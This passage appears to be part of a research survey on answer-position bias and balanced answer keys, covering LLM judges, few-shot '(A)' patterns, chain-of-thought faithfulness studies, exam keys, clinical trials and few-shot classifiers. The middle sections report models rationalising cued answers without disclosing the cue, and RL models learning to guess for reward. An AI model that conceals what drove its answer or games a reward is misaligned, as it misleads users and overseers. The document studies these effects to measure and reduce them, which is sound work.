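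Fein and colleagues reduced the bias by finding and removing the directions in a model's activations that track the answer's position. This cut DeBERTa's spread on mathematics from 27.7 to 4.3 points, but one newer model's spread fell only from 17.2 to 16.0, which may be due to chance. They worry that a language model trained with a biased reward model could pick up the same bias. This seems plausible, but they did not train a language model to test it.

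A model that judges which of two answers is better is in effect taking a multiple-choice test with two options. Developers check for position bias by showing it the same pair again in the opposite order. In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026), GPT-4o-mini picked the same position both times, and therefore a different answer, on 78.7% of the pairs in one dataset. The preferred position varies between judges. *BayesJudge* (2026) recorded 908 order-dependent verdicts from Claude Haiku 4.5 on a set of summaries. The model chose the second text both times in 794 of these and the first text both times in only one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had 142 order-dependent verdicts, split much more evenly between the two positions.

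Published bias figures for judges can differ greatly because they measure different things. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) calculated how far the first position's share of wins differed from one half. The difference was 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.192 for Qwen3-8B. A judge that always chose the first answer would score 0.5. But a judge that wrongly favours the first answer in some pairs and the second in others can score zero on this measure. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark of advertising in chatbot answers, instead counted every verdict that failed to change correctly after the two answers were swapped. Eight judges failed on 31.4% of comparisons on average, and the best failed on 24.4%.

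Reasoning helps less here than it did on MMLU. *Reliability without Validity* predicted that three judges with thinking architectures would all stray by less than 0.05, but only Gemini 3.1 Pro did. One reason may be that many pairs have no clearly better answer. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, reports that judges' position bias is strongest when the two answers are close in quality. The judge then chooses by position, as the model in the worked example did on questions it could not answer.

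### Shuffling, rotating and swapping

Shuffling the options independently for each question removes any systematic skew from the answer key without extra computing. The model keeps its preference but gains nothing from it on average. Luck can still affect the score on a single short test. If the model in the worked example takes a test of 100 questions, most shuffles will put the correct answer at A in 5 to 15 of the 40 it doesn't know, for a score between 65% and 75%. The score would vary just as much if the model guessed evenly among the options. Shuffling also doesn't suit some questions, such as those with "none of the above" as an option or with numbers that belong in ascending order.

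Testers can measure the preference and cancel it within each question by averaging over different orders of the options. Four options have 24 possible orders and ten have 3,628,800, so testers usually use only rotations, which put every option in every slot once and need only as many runs as there are options. They then average the probability the model gave to each option's content across the runs. On a question it doesn't know, the model in the worked example picks A in all four rotations, so each option gets a quarter of its support. Counting only the questions it gets right in all four rotations would give it a score of 60%, the share of questions whose answers it knows. Rotations keep the options in the same circular order, so neighbouring options could still affect the results, though Zheng and colleagues got similar results with other sets of orders that put each option in each slot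 once.

Rotation requires running a four-option test four times. Zheng and colleagues proposed a method called PriDe that needs less computation. It rotates the options on only a small sample of the questions, such as 5%, to estimate how much the model favours each slot. On the remaining questions, it divides the model's probability for each option by the estimated preference for that slot, then rescales the results to add up to 100%. Suppose a model's general preference is 40% for A and 20% for each other slot, and on one question it gives A 40%, B 36%, and C and D 12% each. The corrected probabilities are 25% for A, 45% for B, and 15% each for C and D, so the answer changes from A to B. With a 5% sample, the whole test takes about 1.15 times as much computation as a single run. The method assumes that the preference for a slot doesn't depend on what the options say. *Mitigating Selection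 Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO* (2026) describes a later method, CalibraEval, which learns a correction that keeps a model's judgments consistent when the options or their labels swap places.

For judges that compare pairs, the usual remedy is to run each pair in both orders and accept only verdicts that match. This doubles the number of judgments and discards data. At the contradiction rate of GPT-4o-mini above, about one pair in five would be left. Matching verdicts can still be wrong, since a judge that chose at random would give the same verdict in both orders for half the pairs. Developers can also train judges to be consistent, for example by rewarding them for reaching the same correct verdict in both orders.

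Whether rotating the order of the options makes a judge agree better with people depends on how biased the judge is. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) tested judges that score a single answer by choosing among five descriptions of quality, and found that the order of the descriptions affected their choices. The researchers compared ten judgments per answer spread evenly over rotations of the descriptions with ten made in one fixed order. Rotation agreed better with human ratings in 8 of 12 combinations of judge and dataset, and the fixed order did so in none. The benefit came with strongly biased judges. For a judge with little bias, rotation is a useful check but probably won't improve its ratings.

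### Questions without options

A free-form question has no answer positions, so it removes both the skewed key and anything a model could gain from it. However, free-form answers are harder to mark. A program can mark a multiple-choice test by comparing letters with the key, which is a large part of why such tests are so common. A free-form answer needs a grader that can recognize the same answer in different words, and that grader can make mistakes. Zheng and colleagues advise against the halfway measure of deleting the letters and asking the model to choose among the options' texts, because it usually lowered accuracy.

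The case for free-form questions is stronger in training than in testing. On a fixed test, a model that favours one answer position benefits only if that position happens to be correct more often than the others. In reinforcement learning, a model tries answers and training reinforces those that earn a reward, so the model can learn to favour the most common correct position. If 40% of the correct answers are at A and 20% at each of the other three positions, guessing A earns a reward twice as often as any other guess, and training will push the model towards A. Shuffling the answers removes that incentive, but a guess still earns the reward a quarter of the time, and training then reinforces whatever reasoning came before it. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) similarly conjectures that, on science questions, guessing and then checking always beats giving up when only the final answer counts.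 It proposes penalizing bad reasoning as well as wrong answers, but has not tested this in training.

The Kimi Team (2025) reports in *Kimi k1.5* that it excluded multiple-choice, true/false and proof questions from reinforcement learning because a model can reach the right answer by wrong reasoning. For the remaining questions, the team had a model guess the answer without reasoning and dropped any question it got right within eight tries. Eight independent random guesses would include the right answer to a four-option question 90% of the time, so this filter would have removed most multiple-choice questions anyway. But if the model guessed A every time, questions with a different correct option would pass the filter. The team did not report a comparison with a model trained on the excluded questions, so the size of the benefit is unknown. It still used multiple-choice tests such as MMLU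 to evaluate the finished model, where a lucky guess raises the score but does not affect training.

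## Example questions whose answer is always "(A)"

A model with no preference for any answer position can acquire one from the prompt. Developers often use few-shot prompting, which places a few solved questions before the one they want answered to show the model the format and kind of reasoning they expect. Because this technique relies on in-context learning, the model may also learn patterns the developer did not mean to show it. If the correct option in every example happens to be "(A)", the model may learn to favor "(A)".

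In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) took tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning problems, and reordered the options in the worked examples so that the correct answer was always "(A)". They had GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0, an early model from Anthropic, reason step by step about a new question. The models often picked "(A)" when it was wrong and wrote detailed reasoning in its favour. According to Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, accuracy fell by as much as 36%, and the reasoning never mentioned the order of the options. Turpin and colleagues also tested two other cues, including a user's remark suggesting an answer, so the "(A)" pattern alone may have reduced accuracy by less.

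Reasoning did not protect the models from this bias, although it usually weakens their preference for certain answer positions when the prompt has no examples. In *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024) note that models sometimes reasoned their way to the biased answer when they would have given an unbiased one without reasoning.

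### Why a few examples are enough

A short calculation shows how quickly a constant letter becomes convincing. Suppose a reader starts out thinking there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the answer key is "(A)" throughout. Otherwise, the reader assumes, each of the four letters is equally likely on every question. Bayes' rule says to multiply the odds between two hypotheses by how much better one of them predicted what happened. A constant key predicts each "(A)" with certainty and a uniform key predicts it with probability one quarter, so every "(A)" multiplies the odds by 4. After n examples, the odds in favour of a constant key are

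4ⁿ to 999

| Examples seen, all "(A)" | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odds that the key is constant | 1 to 999 | 1 to 250 | 1 to 16 | about even | 16 to 1 | 1,050 to 1 |
| Chance that the next answer is "(A)" | 25.1% | 25.3% | 29.5% | 63.0% | 95.7% | 99.9% |

Suppose the reader also judges, from the question's content alone, that C is 90% likely and A is 4% likely. Multiplying these figures by the chances the pattern gives each slot produces the combined odds. After five examples, C is still more than four times as likely as A, but after seven, A is about three times as likely as C. The pattern should therefore mislead the model most on questions it finds hard. The effect builds more slowly when there are fewer options. With two, each example only doubles the odds that the pattern is real, so it takes ten examples to make those odds even.

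The calculation considers only these two hypotheses. A third possibility is that whoever wrote the prompt put the correct option first in the examples but shuffled the options in the scored question. That predicts the examples exactly as well as a constant key does, so no number of examples can distinguish the two. A reader who thought them equally likely at the start would never put the chance of another "(A)" above 62.5%. The calculation also assumes that the reader weighs the evidence correctly, which language models often fail to do.

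### Earlier findings on the order of examples

Two studies from 2021 had already shown how strongly the arrangement of examples affects OpenAI's early models. *Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) found that GPT-3 favoured whichever answer was most common among the examples. Even a single example could sway the model, though it would hardly have affected the ideal reader described above. On a task with 14 topics, average accuracy fell from 36.0% without examples to 25.9% with one, and the researchers traced such drops to the model repeating that example's answer.

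GPT-3 also favoured the most recent answers. After three positive film reviews and then a negative one, a small version of the model labelled nearly 90% of new reviews negative. The order of the examples makes no difference to the ideal reader, who multiplies the odds by the same factors in any order, but rearranging the same four reviews moved GPT-3's accuracy from 54.3%, close to chance, to 93.4%.

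Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, tried all 24 orders of four examples and found no order that worked well across models. One order gave 88.7% accuracy with the largest GPT-2 model and 51.6% with the next largest. Most of the bad orders made the model give the same label to far too many items. On some tasks, larger models were less affected by order. The largest GPT-3 was almost unaffected when classifying film reviews, but its accuracy still varied considerably when telling subjective sentences from objective ones.

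Zhao and colleagues proposed a correction similar to the one for slot preferences. They replaced the new question with a meaningless input such as "N/A", measured which answer the model favoured, and divided that preference out of its later predictions. This raised average accuracy by up to 30 points, though Lu and colleagues found that results still varied widely from one order to another. *Order Matters* (2025) also reports that order has a significant effect and that universally good orders are hard to find.

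### Whether newer models follow the pattern

The "(A)" pattern has less influence on many later models. Chua and colleagues wanted to include it in their tests, but a later version of GPT-3.5 followed it too rarely to give a usable signal.

Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 medical exam questions, using prompts in which the correct answer to every example was B. When B was wrong, the models picked it only 1% or 2% of the time, and their explanations never mentioned position. But each prompt had only three examples. By the calculation above, three examples should barely move a reader who is fairly sure of the answer, and these models got 86% to 92% of the questions right without any cue. The result is therefore expected, and it doesn't show how the models would respond to ten examples. The models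 did follow explicit hints, choosing a wrong option 74% to 85% of the time when a hint in the prompt named it.

Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2025), in *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, ran an experiment closer to the original. They used part of the same BIG-Bench Hard data, put the correct answer first in every example, and compared a model's accuracy on questions that continued the pattern with its accuracy on questions that broke it. The gap was moderate, and it was about as large for other models as for reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of reasoning.

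This kind of gap doesn't always come from the examples. The same researchers tested image-processing models with several cues, including the order of the options. Many models showed large gaps without any biased examples. Adding 25 biased examples widened the gap for reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning, but not measurably for the others. Researchers who always make A the correct answer therefore risk confusing a learned pattern with an existing preference for A. *When Benchmarks are Targets* (2024) describes a better design, which puts the correct answer to every example in the same position and repeats the test for each position.

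### Whether models disclose the cues they use

Turpin and colleagues' finding about explanations led to a series of studies of reasoning models. Researchers usually ask a question without a cue, ask it again with a cue that points to a particular option, and keep the cases where the model switches to that option. Another language model then judges whether the written reasoning acknowledges the cue.

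Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, used six kinds of hint and found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged them about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, tested the same six categories on 12 reasoning models with publicly available weights. Five of the hints were pieces of text that named an answer:

- a professor's opinion
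- the model's own supposed earlier answer
- a tag containing the answer key
- a remark about what the automated grader expects
- an answer supposedly obtained through unauthorized access

Disclosure of these ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% between models.

Only Young's sixth cue involved order. It moved the target, a wrong option, to position A. It had the least influence of the six cues, changing the answer to the target in 186 of 5,976 runs, or 3%. Even that may be mostly noise, because Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found that models switch answers 1% to 4% of the time when a neutral phrase is added to the prompt. Each of Young's prompts contained just one question, so there was no pattern for the model to detect or disclose. Young does not report a valid disclosure rate for this cue.

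One of the seven cues in Chua and Evans's own study was a pattern that the model had to learn from examples, though none was a pattern of order. A black square appeared beside the correct option in each example and beside a possibly wrong option in the final question. Reasoning models that followed the square acknowledged it 17% to 35% of the time, compared with 47% to 68% when the cue was a professor's opinion. Models without reasoning training acknowledged the square at most 4% of the time, and telling such models to include all relevant factors in their reasoning did not significantly improve disclosure.

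The best recent evidence on an actual ordering pattern comes from Balasubramanian and colleagues. Reasoning models disclosed cues that were more obvious somewhat more often than other models did, but both groups rarely disclosed that the correct answer had always come first. The researchers suggest that models mention a cue when relying on it seems reasonable. In an image task, for example, models readily mentioned using the background to identify a bird, but none mentioned using a person's gender to predict hair colour. The researchers acknowledge that they have no theory to explain the difference.

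Training may also discourage models from disclosing the cue. Chua and Evans collected pairs of responses that gave the same answer to the same question, where only one response acknowledged the cue. They had GPT-4o rate how well each response followed instructions, and it usually gave the higher rating to the one that didn't mention the cue. If developers train models with similar ratings, they will reward silence about cues. This evidence is indirect because GPT-4o stood in for the real reward models.

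Disclosure rates depend on how researchers measure them. DeepSeek-R1 scored 39% in Chen and colleagues' study and 74.8% in Young's, where the hints were more explicit and the judge's criteria may have been looser. The rates also depend on which text the judge reads. In a rougher keyword search, Young found some acknowledgement in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers, so a user who sees only the final answer will usually not learn about the hint.

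### Removing the pattern or its influence

A developer can remove the pattern by shuffling the options in each example. If the shuffles are independent, five four-option examples will all have the same correct letter in only one prompt out of 256, but in 41% of prompts some letter will still be correct at least three times. The harm is greatest when a developer reuses one set of examples for a whole benchmark, because the examples then push the model toward the same letter on every question. With a fresh shuffle for each question, the pushes differ and largely cancel out.

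Developers can't control the prompts that users write, so another approach is to train the model to ignore such cues. Chua and colleagues do this with consistency training. They have GPT-3.5 reason about a question without any cue, then add a cue that points to a random option and train the model to give its original reasoning anyway. They don't need to know the correct answer, because they are only training the model to respond as it would without the cue.

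The researchers trained the model on one type of cue, in which the user suggests an answer, and tested it on new tasks with that cue and eight others. The table shows a selection of the results. Except in the row on swapped texts, the figures show how many percentage points more often the model chose a particular wrong answer when a cue pointed to it. The middle column is a control, for which they trained the model further on its own answers to prompts without cues.

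| Cue | Original GPT-3.5 | Control | Consistency training |
|---|---|---|---|
| User suggests an answer (used in training) | 23 | 16 | 3 |
| An example with a wrong answer | 36 | 28 | 10 |
| Black square beside the correct option in the examples | 52 | 34 | 21 |
| Examples of bets in which good decisions always paid off | 34 | 33 | 25 |
| Verdict changes when two texts swap places | 51 | 48 | 49 |
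| Average of the eight cues not used in training | 43 | 38 | 27 |

The training reduced the effect of the practised cue by 86% and the effects of the other eight by an average of 37%. Some of this reduction came from the additional training alone, which accounts for more than half of the improvement on the black squares. Still, it is encouraging that practice with a user's suggestion also reduced the effect of patterns in examples, which seem to work quite differently.

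Consistency training did almost nothing to reduce the effect of the order of two texts. Chua and colleagues point out that the method needs a prompt without the cue, and two texts always have some order. Shuffling the examples' options removes the "(A)" pattern, so consistency training could be applied to that pattern directly, but they did not try this.

The training makes models less susceptible to cues, but no more likely to acknowledge the cues that still influence them. In a manual check, the original model acknowledged the user's suggestion in 4% of the answers that went along with it, and the trained model in none. The training also hurts performance when the user wants the model to copy something odd. On tasks that required repeating a user's mistakes, accuracy fell from 52.4% to 45.0%. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026)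 compares a newer variant with the original method on Qwen3-8B, again using suggestions from the user.

### Is following the pattern a mistake?

Arguably, a model that follows the pattern is reasoning correctly. If the last ten answers were "(A)", the next one probably is too, as the calculation shows. Users give examples to convey what they have not spelled out, and the model has to guess which patterns matter. Some reasoning models justify their answers this way. In one of Chua and Evans's tests, a Gemini model calculated that one option was correct but chose the option with the black square because the examples suggested that the user wanted it.

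But the user asked for the answer to the question. The Gemini model concluded that the task was to find the square, rather than treating the square as evidence that its calculation was wrong. Using a pattern as evidence is more defensible, but only if the new question comes from the same source as the examples, as it would in an exam. Someone who writes a few examples and then asks about a real problem has no answer key. They most likely put the correct option first each time and forgot to shuffle, so the run of "(A)"s is not evidence about the new question.

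Models also follow cues that the user has told them to disregard. Chua and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 a prompt that included an example with a wrong answer and an instruction to ignore any incorrect labels. The model still gave that wrong answer 36 percentage points more often than it did without the example. Correct inference from the whole prompt would have taken the instruction into account.

The objection is strongest as a defence of the answers, but it does not excuse the explanations. If a model had good reason to rely on the pattern, its explanation could state this, and the user could decide whether the pattern applied. Instead, models produce arguments about the subject matter. An example with a wrong answer led GPT-3.5 to argue that a falling stock of capital goods would do more for economic growth than investment tax credits. Even a perfectly reliable answer key would be no evidence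 for that economic claim. Such reasoning is also hard to detect. In a manual review of GPT-3.5's responses to MMLU questions with cues, 27.2% reached the biased answer through coherent reasoning that supported it, and 24.1% reached it with contradictions or other obvious errors. Careful readers could spot the second group from the text alone, but to detect the first they would need to know the subject or run the question again without the cue.

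## When equal numbers of each answer give answers away

Independent shuffling sometimes produces a lopsided answer key. On a true/false test with 20 questions, one answer will be correct at least 14 times in about 12% of shuffles, and anyone who always picks that answer will score 70% or more. Test designers often prevent this by balancing, which fixes in advance how many times each answer will be correct. With either method, each answer has a 50% chance of being correct on any single question considered alone. But under balancing, each time an answer is correct, it will be correct one fewer time in the rest of the test, so a learner who keeps count can predict later answers.

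### Counting what is left

Suppose a test has n questions with answer A and n with answer B, in random order, and the learner sees the correct answer after each guess. The best strategy is to guess whichever answer has more copies left, or either one when the numbers are equal.

The moments when equal numbers of As and Bs remain divide the test into stretches. The first guess in each stretch has an even chance of being right. If the first answer is A, more Bs than As remain, so the learner guesses B until the numbers are equal again. The stretch contains as many Bs as As, and all its Bs come after the first question, so the learner gets every B right. The learner is therefore certain to get half of each stretch right, or n answers over the whole test, plus any first guesses that happen to be correct.

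It remains to count the stretches. Write C(2n, n) for the number of ways to order n As and n Bs. In C(2k, k) × C(2n − 2k, n − k) of these orders, exactly k of each answer remain at some point. By a standard identity, these products add up to 4ⁿ when k runs from 0 to n. Leaving out k = 0, when the test is over, gives an average of 4ⁿ / C(2n, n) − 1 stretches, so the learner's average score is

n + ½ × (4ⁿ / C(2n, n) − 1)

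With two As and two Bs, the expected number of correct guesses is 2 + ½ × (16/6 − 1), or 2.83 out of 4. Adding up the chances of getting each guess right gives the same result. The first guess is right half the time and the second two-thirds of the time. The third is certain to be right if the first two answers matched, which happens in one-third of the orders, and has an even chance otherwise. Overall, it is right two-thirds of the time. The fourth is always right. Ellefsen and colleagues used the same arrangement when they gave their evolved networks two nutritious and two poisonous items a day.

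| Questions | 4 | 10 | 20 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score, independent draws | 2 | 5 | 10 | 50 | 500 |
| Average score, balanced key and counting | 2.83 | 6.53 | 12.34 | 55.8 | 519.3 |
| Share correct with counting | 70.8% | 65.3% | 61.7% | 55.8% | 51.9% |

The advantage grows with the square root of the test's length, so it shrinks as a share of the score. Balancing in small blocks gives away much more than balancing the test as a whole. On a 100-question test built from 25 balanced blocks of four, a learner who counts averages 70.8 correct answers, compared with 55.8 when only the whole test is balanced.

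### Card guessing and feedback

The argument about ties comes from Diaconis and Graham (1981), who studied experiments on extrasensory perception. In the usual experiment, a subject guesses the order of 25 cards, with five copies of each of five symbols. Without feedback, every strategy averages five correct guesses. A subject who sees each card after guessing can average 8.65. *Guessing cards with complete feedback* (Ottolini and Steinerberger, 2022) describes the best strategy as naming the symbol that has appeared least often so far. Subjects who learn only whether each guess was right can average about 6.6. The figure of 12.30 that Diaconis and Graham give for 20 cards is an approximation for large decks.

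*Guessing about Guessing* (Diaconis, Graham and Spiro, 2020) reports that scores in real experiments of this kind essentially never exceeded 8.65, and that long-term subjects never exceeded 6.63. Counting could therefore explain even the best results if the subjects had feedback. They sometimes got it by accident when they sat in the same room as the person looking at the cards.

The type of feedback matters more when each answer occurs only once, as in some matching exercises. With ten answers, a guesser who sees the correct answer after each guess averages 2.9 right, compared with 1 without feedback. With only right-or-wrong feedback, the average stays below 1.72 however many answers there are (*Extremal expectations in card guessing with partial feedback*, 2026).

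An experimenter who has already used a balanced deck can still correct the score. Diaconis and Graham describe a subject who guessed 14 of 20 cards correctly, with ten red and ten black cards and feedback after each guess. If every guess were a coin toss, a score at least that high would have only a 5.8% chance. Diaconis and Graham calculated the chance that each guess was right given the cards already seen. These chances added up to an expected score of 11.05, so the subject beat expectation by 2.95 cards rather than 4. That is 1.3 standard deviations, which is unremarkable. The same correction would work for any test with a balanced key, provided the tester knows what feedback the learner had.

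### Balanced exam keys

Exam candidates get no feedback during the test, but they can use their own confident answers instead. If a test has equal numbers of each answer, a candidate who knows all but one of the answers can work out the last by counting.

*Seek Whence* (Bar-Hillel and Attali, 2002) found signs of balancing in ten published SATs, the American college admission tests. The correct answer never fell in the same position more than three times in a row, although chance would have produced seven or eight longer runs. In five-option questions, the correct position repeated from one question to the next 16% of the time, instead of the 20% expected by chance. All 30 short sections used every position at least once, which would have a probability below 1 in 10,000 if each position were drawn independently.

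The researchers then simulated candidates who answered the questions they knew, counted how often they had used each position, and chose the least-used position for all the rest. Random guessing would be right about 21% of the time. The strategy raised this to 22% for candidates who knew a tenth of the answers and 33% for those who knew nine-tenths. It worked best in short sections, where candidates who knew nine-tenths of the answers guessed right 38% of the time. On the verbal part of the test, it added 10 to 16 points to a score out of 800, about 50% more than the estimated benefit of coaching. These figures are probably somewhat high for real candidates, whose counts are distorted by answers they wrongly believe are correct. The strategy also requires going back to unanswered questions, which computerized tests that adapt to the candidate don't allow.

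Israel's National Institute for Testing and Evaluation had secretly followed similar rules. In a 25-question section, each of the four answer positions had to be correct four to nine times, never more than three times in a row, and never absent for about a dozen questions in a row. The key was also supposed to include a few short runs of the same position. Only about 17% of random keys meet all these conditions. Because of this research, the institute switched to random keys in 1999.

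Most textbooks at the time recommended balancing. Bar-Hillel and Attali think the textbook writers were comparing it with doing nothing, which leaves the correct answers bunched in the middle positions. Balancing is better than that, but randomizing also removes the bunching, and examiners can announce it without helping anyone. A long run of the same letter might scare candidates away from a correct answer, but Bar-Hillel and Attali tested this and found that it hardly happens. Bar-Hillel, Budescu and Attali later also judged random keys superior in *Scoring and Keying Multiple Choice Tests* (2004). This seems right for exams, since a random key will be roughly balanced on a long test anyway, and forced balance gives away the most on a short one.

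### Guessing the next treatment in a clinical trial

Clinical trials usually enrol patients one at a time, and many assign treatments in permuted blocks, such as blocks of four in which two patients get each treatment in random order. Staff often learn which treatment a patient received. They know it in an open trial, and in a blinded trial side effects or the drug's appearance can reveal it. *Blocked Randomization with Randomly Selected Block Sizes* mentions, for example, immunosuppressive drugs that change colour when exposed to light.

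The statisticians David Blackwell and J. L. Hodges worked out the two-treatment case in 1957, as Diaconis and Graham acknowledge. *The impact of selection bias in randomized multi-arm parallel group clinical trials* describes their model, in which an investigator favours one treatment, perhaps unconsciously, and tries to guess which comes next. When the favoured treatment is probably next, the investigator can admit a patient who is likely to do well, and when the other is probably next, one who is likely to do badly. Suppose these patients score one point above or below average on a health scale, and the investigator admits average patients when both treatments are equally likely. In blocks of four, the favoured treatment will then appear 0.83 points better than an identical rival.

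*Risk of selection bias in randomised trials* puts the chance of correctly guessing the next assignment in a block of four at 83% when one treatment is ahead by one patient, and 100% when it is ahead by two. The 83% is the average of the chances after the first patient in a block (67%) and after the third (100%).

There is still good reason to balance trials, because the patients who enrol, or the care they receive, may change over the months. If most of the early patients happen to get the same treatment, this change can look like a treatment effect, much as drift looked like brain responses in the EEG recordings. A reply to that article, *Risk of selection bias in randomized trials*, accepts that independent randomization is the best protection against guessing, but opposes it in practice because it handles such changes poorly.

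Equal groups give the most precise comparison for a given number of patients, but slightly unequal groups are almost as precise, so the usual argument for equal groups is weaker. A trial that assigns patients by independent coin tosses and recruits four extra patients is at least as precise as an exact split without them about 95% of the time, whether the trial has 100 patients or 1,000.

Several compromises keep some balance while making assignments harder to guess. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, which accompanies a guideline for reporting trials, recommends large blocks or randomly varying block sizes. It cites a study of 179 open trials in which small blocks were associated with subversion of the randomization. Larger blocks do make guessing harder, as the table of test lengths shows, but random sizes help less than one might expect. Every completed block is balanced, so the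 treatment with fewer patients so far is always the better guess, whatever the block size. With an equal mix of blocks of four and six, this rule guesses correctly 69% of the time, compared with 71% for blocks of four alone. Random sizes mainly remove certainty, which would stop an investigator who acts only when sure of the next assignment, but not one who acts on a likely guess. For example, if the first two patients in a block get treatment A, the third must get B in a block of four, but has a one-in-four chance of getting A in a block of six.

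The reply mentioned above rejects permuted blocks altogether and prefers methods that only limit how far one treatment can get ahead. One of these, the "big stick", tosses a coin for each patient unless the difference has reached the limit, when the next patient gets the treatment that is behind. Blocks of four allow a difference of at most two, and a guesser is right 70.8% of the time. With a big stick that has the same limit, a guesser is right 62.5% of the time in a long trial. This looks like a clear improvement for anyone who can accept slightly unequal groups at the end.

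### Gellermann's sequences for animal experiments

Psychologists who train animals to choose between two options worry instead that a habit will look like learning. An animal that always goes left, or that alternates between left and right, will get at least seven of ten random trials right about 17% of the time without having learned anything about the task. Experimenters often treat 70% correct over several sessions as proof of learning. These chance successes can also strengthen the habit by rewarding it.

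Gellermann (1933), in *Chance orders of alternating stimuli in visual discrimination experiments*, listed 44 sequences of ten trials meant to prevent this. Jadoul, Duengen and Ravignani (2023), in *PyGellermann*, provide a program that generates such sequences at other lengths. For ten trials with the correct responses A and B, they state the rules as follows:

- A and B are each correct five times.
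- Neither is correct more than three times in a row.
- Each half contains at least two of each.
- The correct response changes at most five times.
- Simple alternation (ABAB) and double alternation (AABB) both score close to 50%.

These rules counter the habits they were designed for, but they make some answers predictable. An animal that kept count would always know the tenth answer, and after three As in a row the next answer must be B. Ten independent trials contain 10 bits of uncertainty, but a sequence chosen at random from Gellermann's list contains only 5.5. Jadoul and colleagues acknowledge that the constraints help a rational learner, but defend them as protection against irrational habits in sessions that may have as few as ten trials. They recommend using more trials where possible.

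Some experimenters use only the rule against more than three in a row, which rewards the alternation Gellermann wanted to defeat. If the order is otherwise random, a learner who always expects a change is right four times in seven. Herrera and Treviño (2015), in *Undesirable Choice Biases with Small Differences in the Spatial Structure*, simulated a chooser that ignored the stimuli and tended to repeat choices that had recently been rewarded. Over a wide range of settings, it made more long runs of choices to the same side under this rule, which was supposed to discourage them, than with fully random sequences. In some of these settings, its rewards under the rule fell 2% to 3% below chance. The study did not test real animals, so it shows that a constraint can backfire but not how often.

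### Image classifiers that see the whole test

A balanced test can also give away answers without any feedback if the learner sees all the questions at once. In few-shot image classification, a system gets a few labelled examples of each of several new classes and must classify a batch of unlabelled images. A typical batch has 75 images, 15 from each of five classes. *Inductive* methods classify each image separately, while *transductive* methods classify the whole batch together.

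Equal class sizes help a transductive method. Suppose 20 images in a batch look more like dogs and 10 look more like wolves. If the method assumes 15 of each, it can relabel the five least dog-like of the 20 as wolves, and many of these changes will be right. If the batch has 20 dogs, the assumption forces mistakes.

Veilleux, Boudiaf and colleagues (2022), in *Realistic Evaluation of Transductive Few-Shot Learning*, found that leading methods assume equal class sizes. PT-MAP, which had the best published results on several benchmarks, requires them, and TIM penalizes unequal ones. The researchers kept the batches at 75 images but drew the class sizes at random. The table gives accuracy on mini-ImageNet, a standard benchmark, with the same type of network throughout. The accuracy of SimpleShot, an inductive method, did not change significantly.

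| Method | One example per class: equal sizes | One example: varied sizes | Five examples per class: equal sizes | Five examples: varied sizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleShot | 63.0% | 63.0% | 80.1% | 80.1% |
| PT-MAP | 76.9% | 60.1% | 85.3% | 67.1% |
| TIM | 71.8% | 67.3% | 83.9% | 79.8% |
| LaplacianShot | 70.1% | 65.4% | 82.1% | 81.6% |

With one example per class, varying the class sizes turned PT-MAP's 14-point lead over SimpleShot into a 3-point deficit. PT-MAP lost 17 to 20 points on mini-ImageNet, depending on the network and the number of examples. TIM lost less, partly because the researchers had retuned its penalty for varied sizes; the original version lost up to 20 points. Looking at the whole batch can still help when sizes vary. A version of TIM that tolerates unequal classes beat SimpleShot with both one example per class (67.4%) and five (82.5%). *Towards Practical Few-Shot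 Query Sets* (2022) also reports that seven leading transductive methods lost accuracy in a more realistic setting.

Using class sizes is legitimate if the user knows them. In most applications nobody does, because that would require the labels the system is supposed to provide. Testing on batches with varied class sizes is therefore the better default. It also takes little work, since the designer only has to draw the sizes before choosing the images.

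### Language models and balanced keys

A language model that answers many questions in one prompt can see its earlier answers, much like an exam candidate. If the prompt also reveals the correct answers to those questions, the model has full feedback. No one seems to have published a test of whether models exploit a balanced answer key under these conditions.

The nearest evidence comes from *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning* (2026), which gave models between 4 and 30 examples whose labels strictly alternated. On some tasks, some models' answers flipped depending on whether the number of examples was odd or even. The experiment can't show whether the models were continuing the alternation, evening out the counts, or just copying the last label. Its examples also followed a fixed pattern rather than a balanced random order.

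Researchers could test this directly by giving a model 20 two-option questions it cannot answer, revealing the correct answer after each, and comparing its scores on balanced keys with its scores on keys where each answer is chosen independently. A model that counted perfectly would average 12.3 correct answers on the balanced keys and 10 on the others, and a few dozen runs should be enough to detect the difference. Models might also do worse than chance. GPT-3 tended to favour whichever answer was most common among its examples, and a model with that habit would average 7.7 on a balanced key.

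Developers who use models to write tests should also consider how they ask for balanced answer keys. Tang and colleagues asked models to even out their keys, and *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) describes a similar request to spread the correct answers to medical questions about evenly from A to D. A model that writes each question in a separate conversation cannot count its earlier answers, so even a perfectly uniform spread gives nothing away. But if it writes the whole test at once and evens out the totals, the key gives answers away in the same way as the SAT's.

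## Reinforcement-learning episodes with fixed starts and fixed lengths

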